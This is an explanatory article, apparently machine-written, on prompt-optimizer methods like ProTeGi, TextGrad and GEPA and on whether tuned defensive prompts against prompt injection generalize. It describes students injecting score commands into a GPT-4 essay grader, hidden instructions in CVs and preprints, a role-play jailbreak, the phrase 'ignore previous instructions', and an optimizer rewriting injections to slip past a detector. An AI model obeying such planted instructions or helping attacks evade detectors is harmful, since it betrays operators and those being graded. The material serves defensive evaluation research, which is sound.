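# Language-feedback optimizers in attack and defense: do tuned defensive prompts generalize?

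## Attacks, defensive prompts and what it means for a defense to generalize

A language-feedback optimizer improves a text by repeatedly testing it, having a language model criticize it in writing, and rewriting it. In AI security, the text can be an attack on a chatbot or the instructions that protect the chatbot. Researchers disagree about whether instructions tuned this way resist attacks in general or only the attacks used during tuning.

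### Models, prompts and attacks

A large language model, the program behind a chatbot, repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers train it further to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. A company building a product on such a model can often specialize it without new code by writing a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's input. The model receives both as one text, as IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* explains. For example, a system prompt that lists marking criteria and asks for a score out of ten turns a general chatbot into an essay grader.

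*Large Language Model as an Assignment Evaluator* (Chiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a grader, which National Taiwan University used in spring 2024 in a course with 1,028 students. The prompt contained the grading criteria, the student's essay and an instruction to GPT-4 to put the final score on the last line, which a script then extracted. Some students submitted no essay. One of them sent only a request to print a final score of 10/10, and the grader gave it an average of 8.5 over 20 runs. Another student added a marking rule to the end of a normal essay and got 94 points on a ten-point scale every time. The course did not forbid such tricks, and 47% of the students tried one.

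Prompt injection is the use of instructions hidden in material a model reads to divert it from its task. The material often comes from someone with no access to the system. For example, a job applicant can hide an instruction in a CV for a recruiter's AI to approve it for interview. *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*, in Smithsonian magazine, says that reporters for Nikkei Asia found 17 scientific preprints with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them.

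In a jailbreak the attacker is the user, who wants the model to do something its developer has trained it to refuse. Suppose a chatbot refuses to write insults about real people. A user asks instead for a scene in a play where one character reads out a list of insults about the user's neighbor, and the chatbot writes it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, draw the line between the two attacks by who controls the input, and they point out that the defender's job differs too. Against a jailbreak the model can simply refuse. A grader that refuses to mark any essay with an instruction in it has stopped the injection and has also failed to mark the essay. (The Taiwanese students sat somewhere in between, since they ran the grader on their own work, but what they displaced was the operator's task.)

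### Why operators defend with prompts, and why that is weak in principle

The Taiwanese grader's prompt already ended with a defense, a line after the essay instructing the model to ignore any changes to the criteria or the score. A passage like this is a defensive prompt. The term also covers a whole system prompt written to resist attacks, and the instructions for a separate model used only to flag attacks.

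Operators have practical reasons to work this way. Many of them rent a model over the internet and cannot change its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. A prompt-level defense can be added to a model already in service without retraining, as Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) note in *AlcaTRAz* of their method, which edits the user's text before the model sees it. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS*, describe prompt-based detection as lightweight and interpretable. Anyone can read a defensive prompt to see what it forbids, and changing it takes minutes.

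The weakness of a defensive prompt is that it reaches the model as text, just as the attack does. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares the problem with SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers solved this with parameterized queries, which make the database engine treat a user's entry as data whatever it contains. A language model has no equivalent mechanism, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Operators can mark off untrusted text with special symbols or put a warning beside it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* says these measures are useful but create no hard security boundary.

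*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists stronger remedies, such as typed regions of text or an outside program that decides which content may authorize an action, but a prompt cannot implement any of them. Blocking known phrases does not help much either, because, as David C observes, an attacker has endless ways to reword "ignore previous instructions".

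Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn this into a formal argument. A model converts every token into a vector, a list of numbers, and uses the same conversion table for the operator's text and the outsider's. Imagine an ideal observer who sees only the model's internal representation of some piece of text and must guess which of the two wrote it, when both are equally likely. The lowest error rate the observer can reach is

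$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{trusted}}, P_{\text{untrusted}})\bigr)$$

Here TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sets of representations have the same distribution and 1 when they do not overlap at all. At a distance of 0.9, the observer still errs 5% of the time. For single words the overlap is certain, since "please" gets the same vector in a system prompt and in an essay. Deeper in the model, each vector also reflects the surrounding text. Pant and colleagues assume the overlap there rather than derive it, so that part of the argument depends on the assumption. They add that a finite set of examples cannot prove that a model will treat every possible encoding of the same message alike, a limit that applies directly to tuning.

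This rules out a perfect defense inside the model. The theorem still allows a defensive prompt that fails once in a million attempts, which most operators would gladly accept. How often real defensive prompts fail, and against which attackers, has to be measured.

### Measuring attacks and defenses

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that succeed. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) use this definition in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, so 40 successes on their 160 forbidden questions would give a rate of 25%. The rate depends heavily on what counts as one attempt. For one of their attacks, they generated 50 responses to each question and counted a success if any of the 50 worked. If each response has an independent 5% chance of success, that rule gives a rate of about 92%.

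An evaluation also needs a judge to decide whether an attack succeeded. When an injection tells an AI agent to send an email, a program can check whether the email went out. Jailbreaks are harder to judge, and the judge is usually another model. Chu and colleagues had GPT-4 check whether a response did more than restate the question, whether it gave the attacker the expected answer, and whether it contained any of the requested content. An attack counted as a success only if the response met all three criteria. GPT-4's verdicts matched human labels on about 95% of 640 responses.

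Other judges do far worse. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested judges on 596 responses that people had already labeled. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the harmful ones, while a small general-purpose model with a short rubric caught 6%. The same defense could therefore look broken under the first judge and nearly perfect under the second. Gao tested only small open models as prompted judges and did not tune the rubric, so the 6% figure is little evidence about GPT-4. But in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) compared leading judges with human judgments under the shifting conditions of adversarial tests and found that the judges were on average no better than chance.

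A bad judge is more dangerous when paired with an optimizer, because the optimizer selects prompts that the judge scores highly. Gao found that putting a single sentence of refusal in front of harmful text flipped between 39% and 88% of the prompted judges' correct verdicts. Such judges could give a very high score to a defensive prompt that gets a model to apologize first and then comply.

Detection needs two numbers. The Taiwanese staff later asked GPT-4 to look for manipulation in one assignment, and it flagged about 44% of the students, the same share that had admitted to it. That is encouraging, but a detector can flag the right number of essays and the wrong students. The true positive rate is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and the true negative rate is the share of harmless inputs that it lets through. Take 100 essays, 10 of them with injections, and three possible detection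 prompts:

| Detection prompt | Attacks flagged | Honest essays let through | True positive rate | True negative rate | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Flags nothing | 0 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Tries to tell them apart | 8 of 10 | 81 of 90 | 80% | 90% | 85% |

The first prompt catches every attack, but it also flags every honest student in the class. Liu and colleagues therefore tune their detection prompts on a weighted sum of both rates. The weights are equal by default, which gives the average in the last column.

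A result close to the first row has occurred in practice. Reš and colleagues tested Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and scored how fully each response met the request on a scale from 0 to 10. Llama Guard lowered the average score on attacks from 6.65 to 1.30, the lowest of any defense they compared, but it also lowered the average on ordinary Quora questions from 8.62 to 1.10. They warn that their thresholds and implementation may be partly responsible.

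When attacks are rare, a prompt that catches most attacks and wrongly flags few honest essays can still produce mostly false alarms. The third prompt in the table catches 352 attacks and wrongly flags 56 honest essays when 440 of 1,000 essays are attacks. When only 10 of the 1,000 are attacks, it catches 8 and wrongly flags 99 honest essays.

### Four tests of a defense

Suppose an optimizer has tuned the grader's defensive prompt on 40 essays. One attacking program wrote all the injections in them, and it most often uses a fake note from the teacher. Four tests measure different properties of the tuned prompt.

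- The same-attacker test uses new essays with injections from the same program. A pass shows that the prompt does more than recognize the 40 texts.
- The new-attack test uses kinds of attack that were absent from tuning. One Taiwanese student, for instance, submitted a solved math exercise and told the grader to award the higher of the two marks. The tester has to fix these kinds in advance, since anyone who picks them after seeing the results can find a few that the defense happens to block.
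- The adaptive test lets an attacker optimize against the finished defense: submit, look at the score, rewrite, submit again.
- The new-model test moves the unchanged prompt to a model it was not tuned for. A detection prompt that Liu and colleagues tuned on GPT-4.1-mini flagged 84% of attacks there, 98% on Gemini-2.5-flash and 15% on GPT-4.1-nano.

A defensive prompt overfits the attacker if it passes the same-attacker test but fails the new-attack test or the adaptive test. Failing on a new model is a separate problem, because the prompt may state a sound rule that a weaker model cannot apply. These four tests are the standard for assessing every study that follows.

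In the new-attack test, rewording an old attack does not make it new. He and colleagues define an attack strategy as a way of overriding the user's instruction, such as claiming that the task is already complete. By that standard, a fake note from the headmaster is the same attack as a fake note from the teacher, while the math exercise is a different attack.

### What the attacker knows

Reš and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker at the first level is unaware of the defense and writes for an undefended model. An attacker at the second knows that some defense exists but not what it is, like a student who guesses that the grader's prompt contains a warning. The strongest attacker, at the third level, knows the exact text or rule and can tailor the attack to it. The Taiwanese students were at the third level because the staff published the grading prompts.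 Each student could also run the grader about 80 times per two-week assignment for free.

Machine-learning researchers call an attacker "adaptive" if the attacker knows the defense, while security specialists mean one who refines an attack by repeatedly querying the target, as He et al. note. These advantages are separate, since a student who has never seen the prompt can still resubmit 80 times. The adaptive test requires the attacker to refine the attack, but the attacker's knowledge can vary, which changes how hard the test is.

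Security researchers usually assume the worst on both counts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue that defense evaluations should do the same. They complain that most defenses have been tested only against fixed collections of old attacks or generic optimizers with small budgets. Reš and colleagues tested only an attacker who doesn't know the rule, and claim no robustness against one who does.

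### General rules or patches

After the second homework, the Taiwanese staff rewrote their grading prompts using the attacks they had collected and some published defensive techniques. Students reported that the grader was still "ridiculously vulnerable" on the last assignment that used it. This is weak evidence, because the staff tuned the prompts by hand and Chiang and colleagues give no success rate for the new prompts. But it raises the question of whether better tuning would have helped, or whether tuning on old attacks only ever blocks the methods attackers have already used.

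Tuning may produce prompts that contain general rules about manipulation. In one run by Liu and colleagues, the first detection prompt told the model to look for passages that strayed off topic, and the model flagged 4% of real student attacks. After eight rounds, the prompt warned against indirect appeals, conditional statements and any phrasing that stressed only an essay's strengths, and the model flagged 85%. None of those warnings names a particular attack, and together they come close to describing what it means to manipulate a grader. But the final prompt also tells the model to flag anything ambiguous, and the share of honest essays it let through fell from 99% to 89%. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model being quicker to flag any essay.

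Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break the prompt defenses they tried, and they conclude that a carefully tuned prompt can block a fixed set of attacks but does not generalize. A possible explanation comes from He and colleagues, who suggest that an automated attacker that finds one working trick tends to repeat it in new words, so training on thousands of its successful attacks may fix only one weakness. They retrained a model's weights and not its prompt, but a prompt optimizer that learns from the same repetitive attacker would face the same difficulty. In their comparison, the larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defense. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that 19 of 40 test tasks were hijacked with that defense, compared with 11 for the defense trained on the smaller collection. Forty tasks is a small sample, and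 He's team had picked them because simple attacks already worked on them.

Both answers predict a pass on the same-attacker test, so a pass does little to tell us which is right. They predict different results on the math exercise, where a rule against any text that tries to influence the mark should catch the attack but a patch against fake notes from the teacher should not. The truth may also lie between the two answers, since a prompt could state a rule general enough to stop nearly everything that students think of and still miss some wording that a patient search will find.

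## How an optimizer learns from written criticism

An operator starts a language-feedback optimizer by giving it an initial prompt, some examples with known answers, and a judge. The optimizer then repeats the same steps until its budget runs out.

### One round

Take a detector that screens essays for injections before the grader marks them. Its first prompt tells the model to flag any essay that gives the grader a command. The operator has 40 essays, 20 with an injection and 20 without. With invented numbers, a round could go like this:

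1. The optimizer runs the prompt on the essays. The model flags 12 of the 20 injected essays and lets through 19 of the 20 clean ones, so the true positive rate is 0.60 and the true negative rate is 0.95. The equally weighted score is 0.775.
2. It collects the failures, which are eight missed injections and one false alarm.
3. A critic model reads the prompt and the failures and explains in writing what went wrong. It might write that the prompt covers only direct commands, while most of the missed essays contain a fake note from the teacher, and that the false alarm was an honest essay about how schools should grade.
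4. An editor model reads the prompt and the criticism and writes several new versions. One tells the detector to flag any passage meant to influence the mark, whoever it claims to come from, but to let through essays that merely discuss grading.
5. The optimizer scores each version. This one flags 17 injected essays and lets through 18 clean ones, for rates of 0.85 and 0.90 and a score of 0.875. Another version flags all 20 injected essays but lets through only 11 clean ones, which brings it back to 0.775.
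6. The optimizer keeps the version with 0.875 and starts the next round from it.

The critic and the editor can be the same model with different instructions. The new prompt wrongly flags two honest students, while the old one flagged one, but the judge accepts it because catching five more attacks outweighs one more false alarm in the scoring. The score is also slightly inflated because the prompt was tested on the same essays used to write the criticism. Most optimizers therefore score candidate prompts on a separate validation set.

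In notation, let $M_p(x)$ be the model's answer to example $x$ under prompt $p$, and let $y$ be the correct answer. Round $t$ uses a batch $B_t$ of examples, a critic $C$, an editor $U$ and a judge's score $J$ on a validation set $V$:

$$E_t = \{(x,y)\in B_t : M_{p_t}(x)\neq y\}, \qquad g_t = C(p_t, E_t)$$

$$p_{t+1} = \arg\max_{p\,\in\,\{p_t\}\,\cup\,U(p_t,\,g_t)} J(p; V)$$

The criticism $g_t$ is the textual gradient. The name comes from the procedure that trains the models themselves, gradient descent, which adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce a numerical error $L$:

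$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

| | Gradient descent | Language-feedback optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Object that changes | Millions or billions of numbers | A text |
| Measure of failure | A smooth numerical error | A judge's score and the failed examples |
| Direction of change | The derivative, which calculus gives exactly for the batch | A critic's opinion about the cause |
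| Size of change | The step size $\eta$ | No counterpart |
| Update | Subtraction | Rewriting |
| Check on the update | Often none at each step | A test of every candidate |

The lack of a derivative matters most because a criticism doesn't guarantee improvement. For a smooth error, a small enough step against the gradient is certain to reduce the error on the batch used to compute it. A revision based on criticism may not, because the critic may misdiagnose the failure and the editor may ignore a correct diagnosis. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from jailbreak detection. The detector had missed a message that asked for common child-grooming techniques "for my school project". The critic wrote that the prompt focused too narrowly on jailbreaks, and the editor rewrote it to detect messages about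 grooming instead. The optimizer can reject such a revision only at the scoring step.

The optimizer also has no setting for keeping its steps small. Pryzant and colleagues let the editor decide how much to change and leave real control of step size to future work, so one round can add a comma or replace the whole prompt. In *TextGrad*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) call the gradient a metaphor, and later experiments cast doubt on whether even the metaphor fits.

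### From scores to traces

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang et al., 2023) introduced OPRO, the simplest of the well-known designs, which has no critic. OPRO shows a model earlier prompts in order of score, along with a few example problems, and asks for a better prompt. This method works well for optimizing a pair of numbers. If the error falls as the pair changes from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 tends to propose (8, 4). With prompts, it is harder to tell from the scores which words helped. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Google's PaLM 2-L scored 71.8% with "Let's think step by step" and 58.8% with a longer sentence that meant nearly the same thing. The best prompt OPRO found, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", reached 80.2%.

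ProTeGi, the optimizer of Pryzant and colleagues, shows its critic four errors at a time and asks for four reasons why the prompt could have caused them. The editor writes a new prompt for each reason, and a third instruction produces two paraphrases of each new prompt. After each round, ProTeGi keeps the four best prompts, a method known as beam search, so it can continue from the other three if the leading one stops improving.

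Second, it avoids spending the same number of test runs on every candidate. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines. At each step $t$ it tests the prompt with the highest value of

$$Q(p) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(p)}}$$

where $Q(p)$ is the prompt's average score so far, $N(p)$ is the number of tests it has had and $c$ sets how much the optimizer favors prompts it knows little about. A poor prompt soon stops getting tests, while a prompt with few tests gets another chance. On jailbreak detection this raised the final F1 score from 0.77 to 0.85 compared with an even split of the same budget. (F1 combines the share of attacks that a detector flags with the share of its flags that are correct.) Across four classification tasks, ProTeGi improved the starting prompts by 15.3% on average and by up to 31%. Scores on the test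 examples peaked after about three rounds, and Pryzant and colleagues suspect that the later rounds began to overfit.

ProTeGi improves one prompt. Many AI systems are chains, in which one model call writes a search query, another reads the results and a third answers. TextGrad extends criticism to such systems by copying backpropagation, the method that works out how each layer of a neural network contributed to the final error. If component $x$ produces $y$ and $y$ affects the outcome $\mathcal{L}$, the criticism of $x$ is

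$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x} = \nabla_{\text{LLM}}\!\left(x,\, y,\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial y}\right)$$

The derivative in this notation stands for a model's written explanation of how to improve $x$, given $x$, $y$ and the criticism of $y$. TextGrad generates these explanations backward through the chain, with one model call for each link, and then has an editor revise each component. In 2024, with GPT-4o as the critic and 36 training examples, it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy at counting objects from 77.8% to 91.9% and its GSM8K score from 72.9% to 81.1%. It can also revise a single answer instead of a prompt, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 51% to 55%.

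*Trace is the Next AutoDiff* (Cheng, Nie and Swaminathan, 2024) introduces Trace, which records every step of a run and gives the whole record to one model instead of relaying feedback from step to step. The record is laid out like a program with its intermediate values, and the model receives it together with feedback on the final output. The model then proposes changes to any of the parts. On Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Trace's optimizer, OptoPrime, reached 78.6%, against 71.6% for an older prompt optimizer. OptoPrime had an advantage in this comparison because it could rewrite some of the surrounding code as well as the prompt. On TextGrad's own tasks, OptoPrime reached similar accuracy to TextGrad about three times faster, because it makes one model call per round however long the chain is.

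### GEPA and the Pareto set

GEPA also learns from traces, and its main addition is a different rule for which prompts to keep. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) noticed in *GEPA* that an optimizer that always revises its best prompt often finds one good idea and then uses the rest of its budget without improving on it. GEPA instead keeps every prompt that has the best score on at least one validation example, unless another prompt does at least as well on every example and better on at least one. The prompts it keeps are called the Pareto set.

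Suppose GEPA tests three detection prompts on seven injected essays. Prompt A catches essays 1 to 6, prompt B catches 1 to 4 and also 7, and prompt C catches only 1 to 3. C drops out because A catches everything C catches and more. B has a lower average than A but stays because no other prompt catches essay 7, so later rounds can still use the wording that catches it. GEPA picks the next prompt to revise at random, with probability proportional to the number of examples on which each remaining prompt is best or tied for best. A therefore has a 6 in 11 chance and B a 5 in 11 chance.

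In each round, GEPA runs the chosen prompt on a few examples and shows a model the full record, including any text the judge produced while scoring, such as a compiler's error message. The model then revises one component. GEPA tests the new version on the whole validation set only if it does better on those few examples. It can also merge two lines of prompts that have improved different components.

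Agrawal and colleagues compared the selection rules on four tasks, changing nothing else. Revising only the best prompt gained 6.05 points over the starting prompts, beam search gained 5.11, and the Pareto rule gained 12.44. In their main comparison, over six tasks with GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA gained 12.19 points on average, compared with 6.11 for TextGrad, 3.27 for Trace, and 5.64 for MIPROv2, which uses statistical search to choose combinations of instructions and worked examples. GEPA also beat reinforcement learning that changed the weights of a small open model by about six points on average, with up to 35 times fewer runs of the system.

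### What leads in 2026

GEPA is now the standard method for comparison, and it still produces solid gains, but it no longer reliably outperforms its competitors. According to *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps on Locally Served Reasoning* (2026), it raised a DeepSeek model's accuracy on 500 competition math problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. Manual prompt writing gained two points, which was not statistically significant. *optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that GEPA's successor raised GPT-4.1-mini's score on a 2025 math competition from 46.67% to 60%.

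In other papers, rival optimizers have outperformed GEPA. The optimizer in *FAPO* (2026) beat it in 9 of 12 comparisons in which both could change only prompts. *PrefPO* (2026) tests an optimizer that learns from preferences between pairs of outputs. That optimizer came first on four of nine tasks, MIPROv2 on three and GEPA on two. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) trained a small model to read ten traces and write a prompt, rewarding it according to how well the prompt performed. The trained model beat both GEPA and TextGrad on two of three benchmarks, even though they used a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as critic. On the third, a planning test, TextGrad scored 0.515, GEPA 0.508 and the trained model 0.466. Claude Opus 5 beat all three there, scoring 0.581, when it simply read ten traces and wrote a prompt. The training needs only modest computing power. Singhal and colleagues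 trained a separate copy of the small model for each benchmark, but all three copies also beat the untrained model on a fourth benchmark that none of them had been trained on.

In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) tested whether the criticism is needed at all by removing it. Chen's control shows a model some randomly chosen examples, asks it for a prompt, tests the prompt and keeps the best one so far. On GPT-4.1-mini it averaged 61.14% over six tasks, exactly the same as GEPA, with 55% fewer runs. But Chen reran the control on one task with a much larger budget after a first attempt went badly, and with the first result its average would have been about 59.6%. GEPA also stayed six points ahead on HotpotQA, where the system has to combine facts from several documents. On simpler tasks, though, most of the improvement people credit to written criticism may come from trying many prompts and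 keeping the best. Injection detection, with its yes-or-no answer, looks more like the simpler tasks, but Chen did not test it.

Chen's results also show that a validation score can greatly overstate test performance. On a test of following precise instructions, the control's chosen prompt scored 96.7% on the validation examples but 51.5% on the test. The more candidates an optimizer tries on a small validation set, the more likely it is to choose one that scored well there by chance. On a math benchmark, a larger budget raised the validation score but lowered the test score.

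The winning prompts range from general rules to collections of fixes for particular examples. One of Chen's tasks requires a system to remove private details from a request before sending it to an outside model. The control's prompt stated a single general rule, and the system scored 94.09%. GEPA's prompt was four times as long, full of exceptions drawn from particular training examples, and scored 90.10%. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA tuned the prompt of an agent that works at a computer's command line. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after one set of tasks and to 195 after a second. The added text was arranged as lessons named after individual tasks. Some of it seemed to hardcode details of the first tasks, and performance on other tasks got worse. A detection prompt that grew this way would become a list of old attacks.

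Evidence on moving prompts between models is mixed too. Agrawal and colleagues tuned prompts on a small Qwen model, and the same prompts raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score by nine points. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) reports that GEPA's prompts did very well on the model they were tuned for but not reliably on others. On both of its benchmarks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with a handwritten prompt than with GEPA's. These results apply the new-model test to ordinary tasks, and they suggest that an operator who switches models would be unwise to assume a tuned prompt still works.

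### Why criticism fades in long chains

An email assistant might use one model to read incoming messages, one to summarize them, one to plan and one to act. If a message contains a hidden instruction and the assistant forwards a private file, the cause may be that the summarizer copied the instruction into its summary. An optimizer that works like TextGrad criticizes the acting model first, then the planner, then the summarizer, basing each criticism on the one before. When the criticism reaches the summarizer, it may be hard to tell from it that copying the instruction was the mistake.

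Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems*, describe two ways that passing criticism from one component to the next can fail. If every component passes on all the criticism it received and adds its own, the message grows until the important line is buried or the text no longer fits in the model's input. If the components summarize instead, they lose the details. For example, "Replace > with ≥ in the loop condition" becomes advice to make the algorithm more efficient, which is too vague for an editor to act on.

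They express the trade-off as a bound. Suppose a criticism has $B$ tokens, each token carries at most $\kappa$ bits of useful information, and each rewriting preserves at most a fraction $\alpha$ of what was there. After $k$ rewritings the useful information $I_k$ satisfies

$$I_k \leq \kappa B \alpha^k$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$, about 11% survives ten rewritings. The message would have to be about nine times as long to deliver the original amount. Chen, Deng and colleagues assume the constant loss per step, so the formula models the problem but does not prove that it must occur.

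Their experiment shows both failures. They lengthened a four-part system for writing code to 20 parts by adding steps such as reformatting. TextGrad's criticism grew from about 2,000 tokens to more than 32,000. With summaries, the share of components that improved after receiving criticism fell from 36% to 5%. The added steps did little, so a 20-part system with more useful steps might behave differently.

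Their remedy starts with a local critic, which refines each component against a checklist until its scores settle. In a second stage, small edits steer the components toward the goal of the whole system, and the optimizer keeps only edits that do not lower the validation score. With this method, the share of useful updates stayed between 37% and 33% as the system grew. It scored 48.72 on HotpotQA, compared with 24.86 for TextGrad and 33.92 for an unoptimized system. Without the second stage, the score fell to 22.3, because each component had become good at its own job in a way that did not help the others.

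Trace and GEPA avoid the relay by showing one model the record of the run, but that record also grows with the system. Cheng and colleagues prove that for some systems, any feedback that points toward an improvement must be at least proportional in length to the number of steps. These problems don't arise when an operator tunes a single detection prompt, but they start to matter when the defense is spread over an agent's many prompts.

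### Swapping the scorer

Nothing in the loop depends on the text being a defense. The interface of *optimize_anything* makes this plain, since it takes any text and any program that returns a score, with optional notes on what went wrong. In simplified form, the defender and the attacker would write:

```
optimize(seed=detection_prompt, evaluator=score_detector)
optimize(seed=injection,        evaluator=score_injection)
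```

`score_detector` averages the true positive and true negative rates. `score_injection` puts the injection into an essay, sends it to the detector and the grader, and counts a success if the essay gets past the detector and receives a higher mark than it deserves. Both conditions are necessary. An essay without an injection easily gets past the detector, so an optimizer rewarded only for evasion would soon learn to leave the injection out.

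On the attacker's side of the invented example, the seed is a fake note from the teacher. The attacker tries it in 20 essays against the improved detector. It gets through in three of them and raises the mark each time, for an attack success rate of 15%. The critic reads the 17 failures and writes that the detector catches passages that openly discuss the mark, so the injection should look like part of the essay's argument. The editor rewrites the injection, and the new version gets past the detector in 11 of the 20 essays and raises the mark in nine, for a success rate of 45%.

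The detector now flags only 9 of 20 attacks. If it still lets through 90% of clean essays, its score is 0.675, which is lower than the 0.775 its first prompt got on the original essays. The defender's round was not wasted, since the new prompt really does catch more of the old attacks. But the 0.875 described those attacks and no others. (Agrawal and colleagues tried such a reversal in earnest, with GEPA searching for prompts that make a model fail.)

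The code is the same for both, but their problems are not. The attacker wants one injection that works and can throw away the rest. The defender has to choose a prompt before the attack arrives, and it has to hold against whatever comes. If $S(a,d)$ is the attacker's chance of success with attack $a$ against defense $d$, the attacker looks for

$$\max_a S(a,d)$$

while the defender would like to choose $d$ to make that maximum as small as possible, and to let honest essays through as well. The ordinary loop does not do this for the defender, because it maximizes an average over the attacks in its collection. Suppose one prompt flags 18 of 20 injections and misses both of those that use a conditional statement, and another flags 17 and misses three at random. The average favors the first prompt. An attacker who discovers conditional statements may then get through nearly every time.

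Only the defender has to preserve usefulness. The defender's score must include clean essays, and every new rule risks catching some of them. The attacker has a much milder constraint, which is that the injection must still work after the editor has disguised it.

The defender has one advantage, better information. An operator can give the critic the full record of a run, while an outside attacker may see only a score. That should slow the attacker down. In experiments on ordinary tasks by Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, optimizers with diagnostic notes improved four to six times faster than those with scores alone, and ended with better results. But OPRO found good prompts from scores alone, and a student with 80 free submissions per assignment gets 80 scores to work from.

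## What theory says about when a tuned prompt generalizes

### Learning from written feedback

Optimizers usually improve faster with written notes than with scores alone. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial mathematical explanation. It models an agent that repeatedly chooses an action and receives feedback in words. Each action has a reward between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. For the essay detector, the action is a detection prompt, the reward is how well the prompt separates attacks from honest essays, and the feedback is the critic's note.

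The agent begins with a set of hypotheses, each a text that describes the problem in enough detail to determine the reward and feedback for every action. A verifier gives a hypothesis a loss of 0 if it fits the feedback received and a penalty if it doesn't. A loss of 0 means only that the feedback so far hasn't contradicted the hypothesis. Xu and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. If the agent bets on heads and the reply is "match", the verifier can rule out 0 but not 0.1 or 0.5. A reply that the coin seems to favor tails would carry more information than "match" or "miss".

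How long learning takes depends on a quantity called the transfer eluder dimension. This is the length of the longest possible sequence of actions in which the agent can't predict any action's reward from the feedback on earlier ones. A reward counts as unpredictable if two hypotheses both fit all the earlier feedback but imply noticeably different values for that reward. The dimension is small when each piece of feedback provides a lot of information about the rewards.

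Their main example is a hidden solution with $m$ steps, where each step has $b$ possible forms. The last column leaves out constant factors.

| Feedback | Growth of the dimension | With $b=10$, $m=5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | $b^m$ | 100,000 |
| Where the first mistake is | $bm$ | 50 |
| How to correct the first mistake | $m$ | 5 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 |

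Their algorithm, HELiX, keeps every hypothesis that roughly fits the feedback so far. If one action is best under all of them, HELiX takes it. Otherwise it tries the action with the highest reward under any surviving hypothesis. Its regret, the total reward it loses compared with taking the best action every time, is at most of the order of

$$T^{3/4}\,(\log N_{\mathcal H})^{1/4}\,\sqrt{\dim_{TE}}$$

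after $T$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. Here $N_{\mathcal H}$ is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart. Because $T^{3/4}$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average loss per round shrinks toward zero. Halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds.

The proof requires the true hypothesis to be in the set, and the agent must be able to work out the rewards that each hypothesis implies. The feedback must also be unbiased, meaning that no hypothesis fits it better on average than the true one. Random errors are acceptable, but a critic that repeats the same misdiagnosis breaks this assumption. An attacker might also break it, because the critic in a defensive loop reads the attacks that got through, and one of them could contain an instruction meant for the critic.

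Unlike HELiX, ordinary optimizers ask a model for its next attempt given the history, which resembles picking one surviving hypothesis at random and acting on it. Xu and colleagues conjecture that this approach has no general guarantee. The optimizer in *Feedback Descent* (2025) also lacks the convergence guarantees of gradient descent. Even HELiX's guarantee applies only to a fixed problem, and the true hypothesis changes if attackers change their methods.

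### A bound from counting prompts

A different branch of theory deals with how far a prompt's score on the tuning examples can exceed its score on new ones. Start with a single prompt $p$, chosen before anyone looks at the examples. Let $\hat R(p)$ be its average score, between 0 and 1, on $N$ independent examples, and let $R(p)$ be its average over everything the same source could produce. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, gives

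$$\Pr\bigl(\hat R(p) - R(p) \geq \varepsilon\bigr) \leq e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$$

An optimizer chooses its prompt after seeing the examples, so the guarantee has to cover every prompt it could have chosen. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens there are $V^L$ prompts of length $L$. The chance that at least one of them has a gap of $\varepsilon$ or more is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, $V^L e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every prompt of length $L$ satisfies

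$$\hat R(p) - R(p) \leq \sqrt{\frac{L\ln V + \ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) gives almost the same formula for prompts up to a fixed length.

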